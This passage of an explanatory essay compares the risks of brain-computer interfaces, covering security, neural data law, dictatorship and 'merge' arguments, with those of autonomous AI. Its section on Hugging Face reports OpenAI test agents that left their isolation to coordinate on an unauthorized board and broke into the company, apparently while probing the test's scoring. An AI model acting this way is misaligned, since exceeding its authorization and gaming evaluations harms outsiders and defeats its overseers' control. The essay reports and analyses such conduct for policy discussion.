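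Manufacturers were then moving from their own radio equipment to consumer wireless standards and phone apps. Many more people understand consumer standards, which helps attackers, but independent researchers can also inspect them more easily. Keeping a design secret is poor protection because it hides flaws from the people who would report them. Stronger security also has drawbacks for patients. It can use more battery power, so a patient may need the next operation sooner, and access controls that block strangers could also delay an emergency doctor.

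The law now addresses part of this risk. Since March 2023, a company applying to sell a connected medical device in the United States has had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, show that it can issue updates, and list the device's software components. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also requires protection against unauthorized access. The American rule applies when a company seeks to sell a device, so it doesn't directly cover implants in early trials, although the FDA can ask about security before it lets a trial start. The rule also does little for people whose older stimulators can't be updated.

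### Companies

A manufacturer can change an implant through software updates, without having to break in. The kind of update that restored Noland Arbaugh's cursor control could also remove a feature, change what the implant records or put a function behind a more expensive subscription, and a user who depends on one supplier has little power to object. The user may have trusted the original manufacturer, but a merger or bankruptcy could transfer the recordings and the decoder to another company, which could make the same changes.

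Companies have a reason to keep neural recordings because more data makes better decoders. The Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group, reviewed the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024 and found that all but one appeared to have access to their customers' neural data with no meaningful limits. Most of these companies sell headsets, not implants. Three Democratic senators later asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate whether companies were safeguarding such data or selling it, according to Fierce Biotech's *Senators call for probe into brain-computer interfaces*.

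Stimulation would create a less familiar incentive. Suppose a company sold a mood implant by subscription and tested a different setting on each of two groups of healthy users. If it kept whichever setting led more people to renew, it might end up with one that made users content with the implant and indifferent to its price. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. Renewals would look like evidence of satisfaction, and users would sincerely report being satisfied.

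No company sells consumers a neural interface that both reads and writes brain activity, and a doctor sets the stimulation for today's patients within limits that regulators have reviewed. But a consumer company that could adjust settings remotely would have a strong reason to try different settings on different users and compare the results, as websites do with page designs.

### Could implants make a dictatorship permanent?

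Andrew warns that governments could use neural monitoring to detect dissent or enforce an ideology, and that it would be easiest to impose in prisons, schools and workplaces. Rafferty (2021) argues that BCIs could make totalitarian rule permanent across the world.

He argues that hidden opposition is dangerous to a dictator because ordinary surveillance can't find people who keep their doubts to themselves. Implants that read thoughts would expose them. Implants that also stimulated the brain could punish a rebellious thought as it formed, or prevent the anger behind it. A regime that used implants to control its people and nuclear weapons to deter foreign armies might never fall. Democracies would still collapse now and then, but none could return. Over a long enough period, every country would become a dictatorship, even if no one conquered the world.

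A simple model separates the steps. Let $p$ be the chance that a free country becomes a dictatorship in a given year, and $r$ the chance that a dictatorship becomes free. In the long run, the share of countries that are free settles at

$$F = \frac{r}{p+r}.$$

If both chances are 0.5%, an invented figure, half of all countries are free. If implants cut $r$ to 0.1%, the share falls to a sixth. If they cut it to zero, the share eventually falls to zero, but slowly. Of the countries free at the start, 61% would still be free after 100 years, and 8% after 500. Rafferty's conclusion that every free country eventually falls therefore holds only if dictatorships never end, though implants that only made them last longer would still do enormous damage.

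Rafferty's first premise is mass adoption, with people buying BCIs as consumer products. Rafferty cites a forecast that the market would reach $3.85 billion by 2027. At Medicare rates for five years of deep brain stimulation, that would pay for about 130,000 implants, and the forecast includes spending on headsets as well. Even a government that forced people to get implants couldn't reach its whole population quickly if the country had a shortage of neurosurgeons.

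A dictator might not need to implant the whole population. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about a tenth. Implanting 10,000 officers and officials would therefore address the larger danger, and 4,000 surgeons doing two operations a week each could finish in under a fortnight. But generals who learned that the ruler planned to control their brains would have a strong reason to remove him first. If he succeeded, he would still have to trust the engineers who ran the system.

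The weakest premise is that a device could write to the brain precisely. No experiment has made anyone loyal to a particular person or unable to criticize a government, and a stimulator that lifts mood might just as easily make a dissident bolder. Rafferty argues that even a state that couldn't control its citizens' emotions could use pain to punish dissident thoughts as they arose. But that would require a decoder that could recognize those thoughts in people who didn't cooperate, and the speech and scanner studies relied on willing participants. Without such a decoder, the state could punish only words and actions, as regimes already do, although it would be using a device that the victim couldn't take off.

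North Korea's regime has lasted since 1948 without implants, and cameras, phones, informers and software that sorts messages cost far less than brain surgery. A citizen who never tells anyone about his doubts can't organize a revolt. But Rafferty has a point, because a regime that could measure hidden opposition would have early warning that cameras can't provide. The economist Timur Kuran has argued that dictatorships can collapse suddenly because many people hide the same opposition until a small protest shows them they aren't alone. Romania's government fell within days in 1989.

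The regime could also last only as long as it had surgeons, factories and replacement parts, because batteries run down, electrodes wear out and scars form. Rafferty's proposed defences include electromagnetic pulses that would disable everyone's implants, but these could also disable pacemakers and hospital equipment. He has more hope for a stigma against non-medical implants than for privacy laws, which governments tend to suspend in a crisis.

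### Who acts when software finishes the sentence?

Software inside a BCI already makes some choices for its user. A speech decoder combines two estimates, one of how well each possible word fits the brain signal and one of how likely the word is in that sentence:

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{signal}) \propto P(\text{signal} \mid \text{word}) \times P(\text{word})$$

Suppose a woman tries to say "I am old", and her brain signal fits "old" better than "cold", by 0.6 to 0.4 (all numbers here are invented). The decoder's language model has learned that people in her situation say "cold" four times as often as "old". Multiplying the two gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "old" and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for "cold", so the decoder gives "cold" a probability of 73% and prints it, even though her brain signal favoured "old". This kind of correction makes decoders much more accurate on average, but the errors it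 introduces push people towards saying what is usual.

Other software writes whole replies. Antonio Regalado reported in MIT Technology Review in 2025 that Bradford Smith, who has ALS and was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has used a chatbot to suggest answers in conversation. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, the chatbot suggested a bouquet of carrots, and Smith chose that reply. The software wrote the joke, but Smith read it, liked it and chose to send it, much as someone might choose a greetings card. He would be much less the author of the reply if the software sent its best guess without waiting for him to choose.

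A user may not have time to confirm each step of a movement. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Jonathan Kao's team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested AI software that instead infers where the user is heading and helps to steer. Three healthy people and one man with paralysis wore electrode caps and tried to move a cursor to targets and a robotic arm to blocks on a table. With the software's help, the paralysed man hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate. He also moved the blocks to their places, which he couldn't do without it.

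It seems fair to call that his action. He chose which block to move, the software helped him carry out that choice, and he could see at once if it went wrong. The case would be different if the arm picked up a block he didn't want. His brain signals would have set off the movement, so in a sense he would have caused it, but he wouldn't have intended it, and the designers would bear more of the responsibility. The experiment also had few possible goals, and they were visible. At home, a copilot that predicted its user would reach for a cup might resist him when he wanted to push the cup away.

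Designers choose what counts as success, and their choice may not match what the user cares about. Bindra treats this as an alignment problem, meaning a gap between the objective the software is trained on and the welfare of the person it serves. A decoder trained to get as many words right as possible gives no extra weight to the rare word that matters most to the speaker. An easy way to reject the output and a record of which words the software supplied would help the user and anyone who later had to decide who was responsible.

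Neither remedy works well for closed-loop stimulation. A user can delete a wrong word, but she can't inspect a change in mood before it happens, and the change may already have affected her judgement of the result.

### What neural data laws leave out

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires lawmakers to regulate the use of technology on people and to protect especially "brain activity, as well as the information derived from it". Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and sued over the recordings the company kept. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court unanimously ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to review the device. Because the amendment protects brain activity as well as information, it could plausibly cover brain stimulation,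 but the case was about data and the court didn't decide that question.

In the United States, legal protection for neural data comes mainly from the states. California and Colorado classified it as sensitive in 2024, and Connecticut, Montana and others followed, according to Mondaq's *Neural Data Is The Next Frontier In Biometric Privacy*. Coverage varies, and Colorado's law applies only to data used or intended to identify a person, so it may not cover data from a headband that estimates attention. In August 2026 California's legislature was close to passing a bill to stop employers from collecting brain data except for safety, CalMatters reported. That exception would presumably allow fatigue monitoring of truck drivers to continue.

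These laws define neural data as information produced by measuring the nervous system. A pulse that changes someone's mood isn't a measurement, so a company could comply with every rule on collection and consent and still choose its stimulation settings for profit. In a closed-loop device, the law would protect the recording that triggered the pulse but would not protect the person from the pulse's effects.

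No federal privacy law specifically covers neural data. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive uses of it, but only case by case, and can't regulate medical devices, which are the FDA's responsibility. The US Senate's *MIND Act of 2025* comes closer to addressing devices that write, because its definition of neurotechnology includes devices that stimulate or alter the nervous system. But apart from one binding limit on federal agencies, the bill would only order the FTC to study the subject and recommend rules. That limit applies to neurotechnology that processes neural data, so it wouldn't cover a stimulator that recorded nothing. PolicySoup's *S. 2925 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee.

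Another federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, could weaken existing protections. The Republican privacy bill, which had a House subcommittee hearing in June 2026, would probably override state consumer privacy laws, according to an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A Senate health-privacy bill that advanced out of committee 22 to 0 in July would add protection. Mondaq's *HIPRA Advances Out Of Senate HELP Committee* reports that the bill would bar companies from giving health information to a government body without a warrant, subpoena or similar order. Whether an attention score from a headband counts as health information would depend on the bill's final wording.

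According to Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar*, Britain doesn't automatically give brain data the extra protection it gives health records. This surprised the 20 members of a citizens' jury that the data regulator convened in 2026, and they wanted a separate legal category for brain data.

The clearest rule on writing to the brain is in the EU's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble mentions machine–brain interfaces as a possible means. The ban would cover software that stimulated users into harmful spending. It would be much harder to apply to a mood implant that made users slightly more content so that they didn't cancel their subscriptions, because a prosecutor would have to show both the distortion and the harm. Device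 regulators could stop some of this earlier by treating any change to stimulation settings for a commercial purpose as a new use that needs its own approval.

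## How these risks compare with those of AI that acts on its own

Elon Musk and Sam Altman each run an AI company and helped found a BCI company, and both have argued that joining brains to AI would make AI less dangerous. If they are right, a society that avoided implants because of their risks would be more exposed to harm from AI that acts on its own.

### The argument for merging

Musk expects AI to become far more capable than people, and he thinks people communicate too slowly to steer it. In a 2024 interview, he estimated that a person averages less than one bit per second over a day, according to *Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on Muskwiki, a third-party wiki about him. Machines might exchange trillions of bits per second, and he compared an AI's conversation with a human to talking to a tree. He co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to speed up communication between people and machines. Ma (2024)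 reported in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* that the company's long-term goal is a closer symbiosis between people and AI.

A faster connection between the brain and an AI wouldn't make anyone safer if the AI had goals of its own. Musk addressed this in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), a blog post about the company's plans. He said that AI that followed the will of many people would bring about what many people want.

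In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argued instead from competition between people and machines. He wrote that superhuman AI is going to happen unless humanity destroys itself first, and that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He therefore thought the best outcome was for people and machines to form one team, perhaps linked by electrodes in the brain or simply by a very close friendship with a chatbot. Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

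Merging with AI would make people safer only if four things are true. Superhuman AI must be inevitable, and it must be likely to come into conflict with people if it stays separate from them. Linking the AI to a person's brain must bring it under that person's control. And enough people must have that link before the dangerous AI exists.

Altman's essay casts some doubt on whether AI is unstoppable. He wrote that the process probably can't be stopped, but ended by calling for worldwide coordination. Governments that could coordinate well enough to manage a merge might also manage to slow the AI development that makes one seem necessary.

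### What Merge Labs promises

Merge Labs, the company Altman co-founded to build an ultrasound interface, claims less than his essay does. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". The announcement describes a BCI as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI, and says that AI software would infer the user's intent from weak and noisy signals. It does not claim that the interface would protect people from AI. Rienzo connects the investment with Altman's view that merging is humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligence, but that view comes from the essay.

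Alex Blania, another co-founder, gave a different reason in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines*. He thinks such a device is as important as human-level AI because it would let people use AI to be more creative and understand more. That would be a reason to build the device even if AI posed no danger.

The founders also told Core Memory that ultrasound would detect what neurons are doing, and that proteins in the neurons would strengthen the signal. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and show detail down to about a tenth of a millimetre. The first devices might sit on the dura. Core Memory presumes that gene therapy would carry the proteins into the brain, but adds that no current therapy could spread widely enough, and that enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

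Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) reports that ultrasound usually tracks brain activity through slow changes in blood flow, so the proteins would have to provide a faster signal. The newspaper expects solid results to take more than a decade, and Blania expects many years of work. According to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, Altman has said that he wouldn't have anything implanted in his head, but would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer.

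### Why a faster channel may not give control

By Musk's own numbers, people with a faster channel would still communicate far more slowly than machines. In October 2026 Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32 bits per second for moving a cursor. A machine that communicates at one terabit per second is about 90 billion times faster. Even at the megabit per second that Musk hopes for, a person would be a million times slower than the machine, and people don't seem to make decisions at anything close to a megabit per second.

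A faster connection to an AI also doesn't give a person control over it. A faster phone line to a dishonest stockbroker lets him cheat his client sooner. A brain link could put AI under a person's will only if someone had already built the AI to do what that person wants, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. This unsolved problem is a large part of why people fear AI. If engineers solve it, people could direct AI safely from a keyboard. Without a solution, a link that can stimulate the brain would give the AI a new way to influence its user.

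Altman's evidence that the merge had already begun shows the same problem. He wrote that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. In each example, the machine influences the person. In *We're not in the merge*, a reply to the essay, Hudson (2017) noted that Altman's idea assumes the machines will want to bring people with them.

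Merging people with AI would also leave every other AI system unchanged. Even if a billion people had safe links to AI, a company or an army could still run a system with no human in it, and that system could cause the conflict Altman feared.

Supporters of merging can fairly reply that people who take in information faster can check more of what AI does. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep a collective grasp on the world without a faster fusion of humans and machines. But a person who has to approve each step will be the slowest part of the system.

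Suppose an AI system carries out a plan of 100 steps, each of which takes it 0.1 seconds. A human partner needs 5 seconds to understand and approve each step. Alone, the AI takes 10 seconds. Together they take

$$100 \times (5 + 0.1) = 510\ \text{seconds},$$

or 51 times as long. If an implant saved a full second per step, they would still take 410 seconds. The numbers are invented, but in any competition where speed matters, a company or an army would have a strong reason to let the AI act without approval. The person could approve only the overall plan, but anyone can do that without an implant.

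One of Neuralink's newest features works this way. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*, the company's engineers built it during a 72-hour visit to the home of a participant who can't speak. He thinks the words "Hey Neuralink", followed by a task, and an agent based on Grok, the AI from Musk's company xAI, does the task on his computer by itself. This is very useful to him, but a healthy person can delegate a task to an AI agent by voice. Noland Arbaugh's implant only lets him control a cursor, although Vance's LIFE magazine cover story *The Merge* describes AI being fused into his brain.

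AI is also likely to arrive first. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all predict superintelligence within five years. They have a commercial interest in that forecast and could easily be wrong. But UNIAN reports that Neuralink wants to start implanting healthy people by 2030, and even selling implants to American patients by then would be early. If superintelligence arrived a decade later than predicted, it could still come before most people had a BCI, let alone one useful enough to answer Bostrom's objection that a screen already provides most of the benefits.

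### A model in which implants fall behind

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, tried to work out how long augmented people could keep up with AI. An organoid is a small piece of brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. Kitamura compared adding BCIs, organoids or both to a person's brain, and assumed that AI's ability grows exponentially:

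$$\Phi_{AI}(t) = \Phi_{AI}(0)\,e^{kt}$$

Here $t$ is time and $k$ is the growth rate. An unaided brain has a fixed capacity, $\Phi_H$. A BCI adds to it, and Kitamura sets no limit on how much it could add with good enough engineering.

The limit comes from Kitamura's assumption that a decision is authentically the user's own only if the user's brain does the processing that makes the consent valid. The brain can exchange information with the machine, but only up to its own capacity. This limits how much processing the user can truly consent to, however powerful the machine becomes, and AI eventually passes that limit. After that, only people with organoids could keep up, because Kitamura counts an organoid as part of the brain.

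Kitamura's conclusion that BCIs alone aren't enough depends almost entirely on the assumption that people can't authentically consent to what they can't follow in detail. But people routinely do authorize such things, as when a patient consents to an operation without understanding the surgery. If that kind of consent is authentic, the limit on augmentation disappears. Kitamura also treats a limit on consent as a limit on how much augmentation can help a person compete, which is a different claim.

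The model gives BCIs zero risk to personal identity by definition, because its formula for that risk depends only on the size of the organoid. The patients who became manic or no longer recognized themselves during deep brain stimulation are a reason to doubt that score.

The exponential growth is more informative than the ceiling. Suppose a BCI could multiply a person's capacity by $M$. AI would go from matching an unaided human to matching the augmented one in

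$$t = \frac{\ln M}{k}.$$

If AI's ability doubled every year, an eightfold augmentation would keep a person ahead for three years, and each further doubling would add one year. This assumes that AI's ability keeps growing exponentially and that a single number can describe ability, and both assumptions are doubtful.

### Would you survive the merge, and would you be allowed in?

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that merging with AI would save the person who merges. In *Artificial You* (2019), she asks whether someone who replaced more and more of their brain with chips would still exist at the end. If a person is a particular living brain, replacing enough of it would kill them. If a person is a continuing pattern of memories and traits, a radical enhancement might break that pattern. Schneider adds that nobody knows whether chips can support consciousness, so the merged being might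 behave intelligently but feel nothing.

Schneider's objection is about replacing or transforming much of the mind. An implant that lets someone control a cursor doesn't replace any part of the mind, and people remain the same people through strokes, amnesia and adolescence. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that strict identity isn't what matters, and that a future person with enough of one's memories and intentions may be good enough. But anyone who wants to merge with AI to escape extinction needs an answer to Schneider, because the successors might remember human lives without being any of the humans who had hoped to survive.

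Torres asks who would get to merge, and predicts that wealthy technologists would never let ordinary people join them. Torres also writes that by Altman's own account most people will be enslaved and then eliminated, but Altman's essay contains no such prediction. Its best case is a team whose members all care about everyone's well-being. Torres treats uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer, as the goal of the merge. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he would love that, but the essay doesn't mention it.

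Still, the essay has nothing about who would pay. Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that he wants as many people as possible to be able to use the technology. But if the treatment cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, most people couldn't afford it, whatever the founders intended.

Torres is more persuasive on dependence. Torres asked a class of 350 at Case Western Reserve University whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate a whole assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. Many of them could have been thinking of the same few classmates, so the result doesn't show how many students depend on chatbots. But if some students have stopped practising how to build an argument, losing access to AI would leave them worse off than before they started using it. Changes can therefore become irreversible in practice without an implant, and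 in far more people.

### Augmenting the people who make AI safe

Augmentation could also help with AI without anyone merging with it. It might make a small group of researchers clever enough to work out how to keep powerful AI under control. They wouldn't have to think as fast as a machine, because they would do the work before the dangerous system existed. This approach wouldn't need a mass market either, since five surgeons who each did two operations a week could implant 450 people in a year.

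Augmented researchers might also build dangerous AI sooner. Bostrom discussed this in *Superintelligence* and thought that augmentation could still help AI safety more than AI development. Developers can improve AI by trial and error, but they might get only one chance to control a superintelligence, so control depends more on foresight. However, AI companies can pay more than safety institutes and could hire the augmented researchers to make their systems more powerful.

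The size of the gain is a bigger problem. Hiring 100 more safety researchers would have about the same effect as making 500 of them 20% more productive, and it would not require surgery. The proposal makes sense only if augmented people could have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have. No experiment has shown that an implant improves reasoning.

A side effect on judgement would also be especially dangerous here, because a researcher whose implant made her slightly more optimistic might approve a system she would otherwise have stopped. Software could offer some help without this risk. Erler and Müller describe proposals for AI advisers that would warn users when tiredness or bias might affect their reasoning, or question them as Socrates did. Some versions would monitor the brain, but a chatbot could do the questioning.

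The proposal would also take time to carry out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They see human augmentation as a possible way to use the time a halt would provide. Genetic methods might serve that purpose as well as implants. Without a halt, researchers would probably have to solve the problem without augmentation.

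### What the agents did at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

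The test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It then moved to contain them.

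This break-in affected one company and was far from the takeover some people fear. It also came out of a hacking test, where agents are more likely to attack something than in ordinary office work. Still, no BCI has done anything comparable. The break-in shows that AI acting on its own can harm outsiders without anyone intending it, and that hundreds of copies can work together on a plan no person gave them.

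### The two risks side by side

| | BCIs today | Independent AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The user, with help from software; in a closed loop, the device within a doctor's limits | The AI system, within whatever limits its operator can enforce |
| How fast the risk can grow | One operation at a time | As fast as an operator can start new copies |
| Who is within reach | A few hundred patients, and later perhaps their competitors | Potentially anyone who depends on a connected computer |
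| Consent | Patients agree to surgery, but can't foresee every change | Users accept terms of service; outsiders agree to nothing |
| Noticing harm | Scans and tests can reveal injury; the user may miss a change in judgement | Victims may notice an attack without knowing what caused it |
| Undoing harm | Scars and lost tissue remain; some changes in mood stop with the current | The operator can shut down copies it controls, but can't recall leaked data |
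| Who gains power | Whoever controls the device and its updates | Whoever owns the strongest systems, or the systems themselves if people lose control |

Far more people use AI than use direct neural interfaces. Neuralink had one participant in January 2024, three by the end of that year and 21 by January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026). By November 2026 it had more than 30. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, or about 40 million for every Neuralink participant.

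Neuralink went from one participant to 30 in 34 months, doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would take nearly 15 more years to reach 1.2 billion people. In 2026 its numbers have grown more slowly, at a rate that would double them in about 19 months. At that pace it would take about 40 years, though surgeons couldn't sustain either rate for long.

OpenAI's weekly user count shows how many people one company's software can reach, often within hours of an update. It doesn't measure how many people independent AI has harmed, since most of those users are asking a chatbot for help. The number of people an independent agent could affect is harder to count and potentially larger, because it includes people who have never used AI. For example, someone who had never heard of OpenAI could have had files on Hugging Face.

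For the individual user, though, a BCI can be worse than an AI agent. An agent can steal a person's savings or shut down the hospital that treats them, but an implant can scar their cortex. A stimulator can also change a user's mood and leave them unable to tell that anything is wrong. The engineers who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face didn't have this problem, because the break-in hadn't affected their judgement.

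AI can affect judgement too. Erler and Müller warn that a company could design an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that serve the company. With a billion users, even a small nudge could do more total harm than a serious side effect in 30 patients. But a chatbot's user can close the conversation, wait before acting on the advice and ask a friend. Stimulation bypasses those defences, which is the strongest reason to treat BCIs as a separate kind of risk.

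The worst outcomes are also further away for BCIs. Torres recalls Altman saying in 2023 that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". The nearest equivalent for BCIs is Rafferty's permanent dictatorship, which would need a device that controls people precisely and surgery on at least thousands of them. Extinction by AI is also conjecture, but it wouldn't require surgery. On present evidence, AI that acts on its own is a much larger danger to the public than BCIs are, though a BCI can be a more intimate danger to its user.

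### The same few owners

The two risks overlap because some of the same people control both technologies. Musk's companies make both the Neuralink implant and the Grok agent that one Neuralink participant starts by thought. Altman runs OpenAI, which invested in Merge Labs, a BCI company he co-founded, although OpenAI describes his role at Merge Labs as personal. *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* (Bowden, 2026) calls the investment circular.

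If one company supplied both the interface and the AI behind it, a user who lost trust in the AI might also have to give up the implant, or at least the software that made it useful. The company could learn from brain recordings how users reacted to its AI, then adjust the AI to suit its own aims. Musk's hope that AI would follow the will of many people would then depend on a few executives.

More competition would reduce a single owner's control. In October 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *'The pieces are finally in place'* that another company, Bridge Neurotech, had raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound and without surgery, about a twentieth of what Merge Labs raised. Rules that let users connect any AI to any implant would also help, just as people can choose between chatbots on their phones.

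### Does AI make unequal augmentation irrelevant?

If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, a slightly better human memory may not be worth much. In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, Sterri expects AI to create enormous wealth while leaving little demand for ordinary people's labour. Suppose Ben can check 10 contracts a day, Ana can check 13 with an implant, and an AI system can check 10,000 for a few cents each. No employer would pay more for the three extra contracts Ana can check. She and Ben would both lose their jobs, which would erase her expensive advantage and end the positional competition between them.

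AI could also make the same small advantage worth much more, as long as people still have to supervise it. Suppose each AI agent does work worth $100,000 a year, and Ben can supervise ten agents while Ana, with her implant, can supervise 13. Her three extra agents do work worth $300,000 a year, which is 20 times the $15,000 that the same 30% advantage might be worth in an ordinary job paying $50,000.

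An implant that improved attention might be extremely valuable while AI still needs human supervisors, but nearly worthless in the labour market afterwards. By then, early buyers could have invested their earnings in the companies that own the AI. They would stay wealthier even if their implants no longer helped them, while people with neither implants nor shares would have no wages with which to catch up.

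If people need implants to follow what AI systems are doing, as Hyperdimensional suggests, unequal access would affect more than jobs, because those without implants would have less say in public decisions. No implant has given anyone this understanding of AI systems. For now, access to good AI and ownership of the companies that make it will likely affect inequality far more than access to BCIs.

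### If implants become safe and cheap, or AI slows down

Safe, cheap implants would remove much of the physical danger and most of the advantage of wealth. But many more people would have them, which would increase the risks that come from widespread use. Employers could expect everyone to have an implant, a faulty update could affect millions of users at once, and society could come to depend on the devices within a few years.

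A headset that could stimulate the brain without surgery would spread faster than any other BCI. Avvenire describes an experiment in which people with severe opioid addiction had weaker drug cravings for up to 90 days after a single 20-minute session of ultrasound aimed at the nucleus accumbens. The result is hopeful for treating addiction, but it also suggests that a device could change what a person wants for months without leaving a scar. In a consumer product, such an effect would make outside control the most serious BCI risk, ahead of surgery and price.

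AI that acts on its own would probably still be the greater danger overall, because better implants wouldn't make AI harder to copy or easier to control. Implants might even add to the danger, because if millions of people had devices that could send signals into their brains, an AI system that had learned to manipulate people could use those devices to influence them directly.

If AI progress slowed, AI that acts on its own would be less dangerous but still a threat, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face already exist. Researchers would have more time to make AI safe, and the objection that implants will come too late would be weaker. Slower AI progress might also delay implants, because OpenAI expects AI to be central to Merge Labs' work. Human abilities would stay valuable for longer, so unequal augmentation would be a more serious problem than it is likely to be if AI keeps advancing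 quickly.

BCIs could rank first only if cheap implants went on sale and AI stayed at roughly its present level, and even then mainly as a source of inequality and pressure to conform. In that case, Ana and Ben would again be competing mainly with each other.
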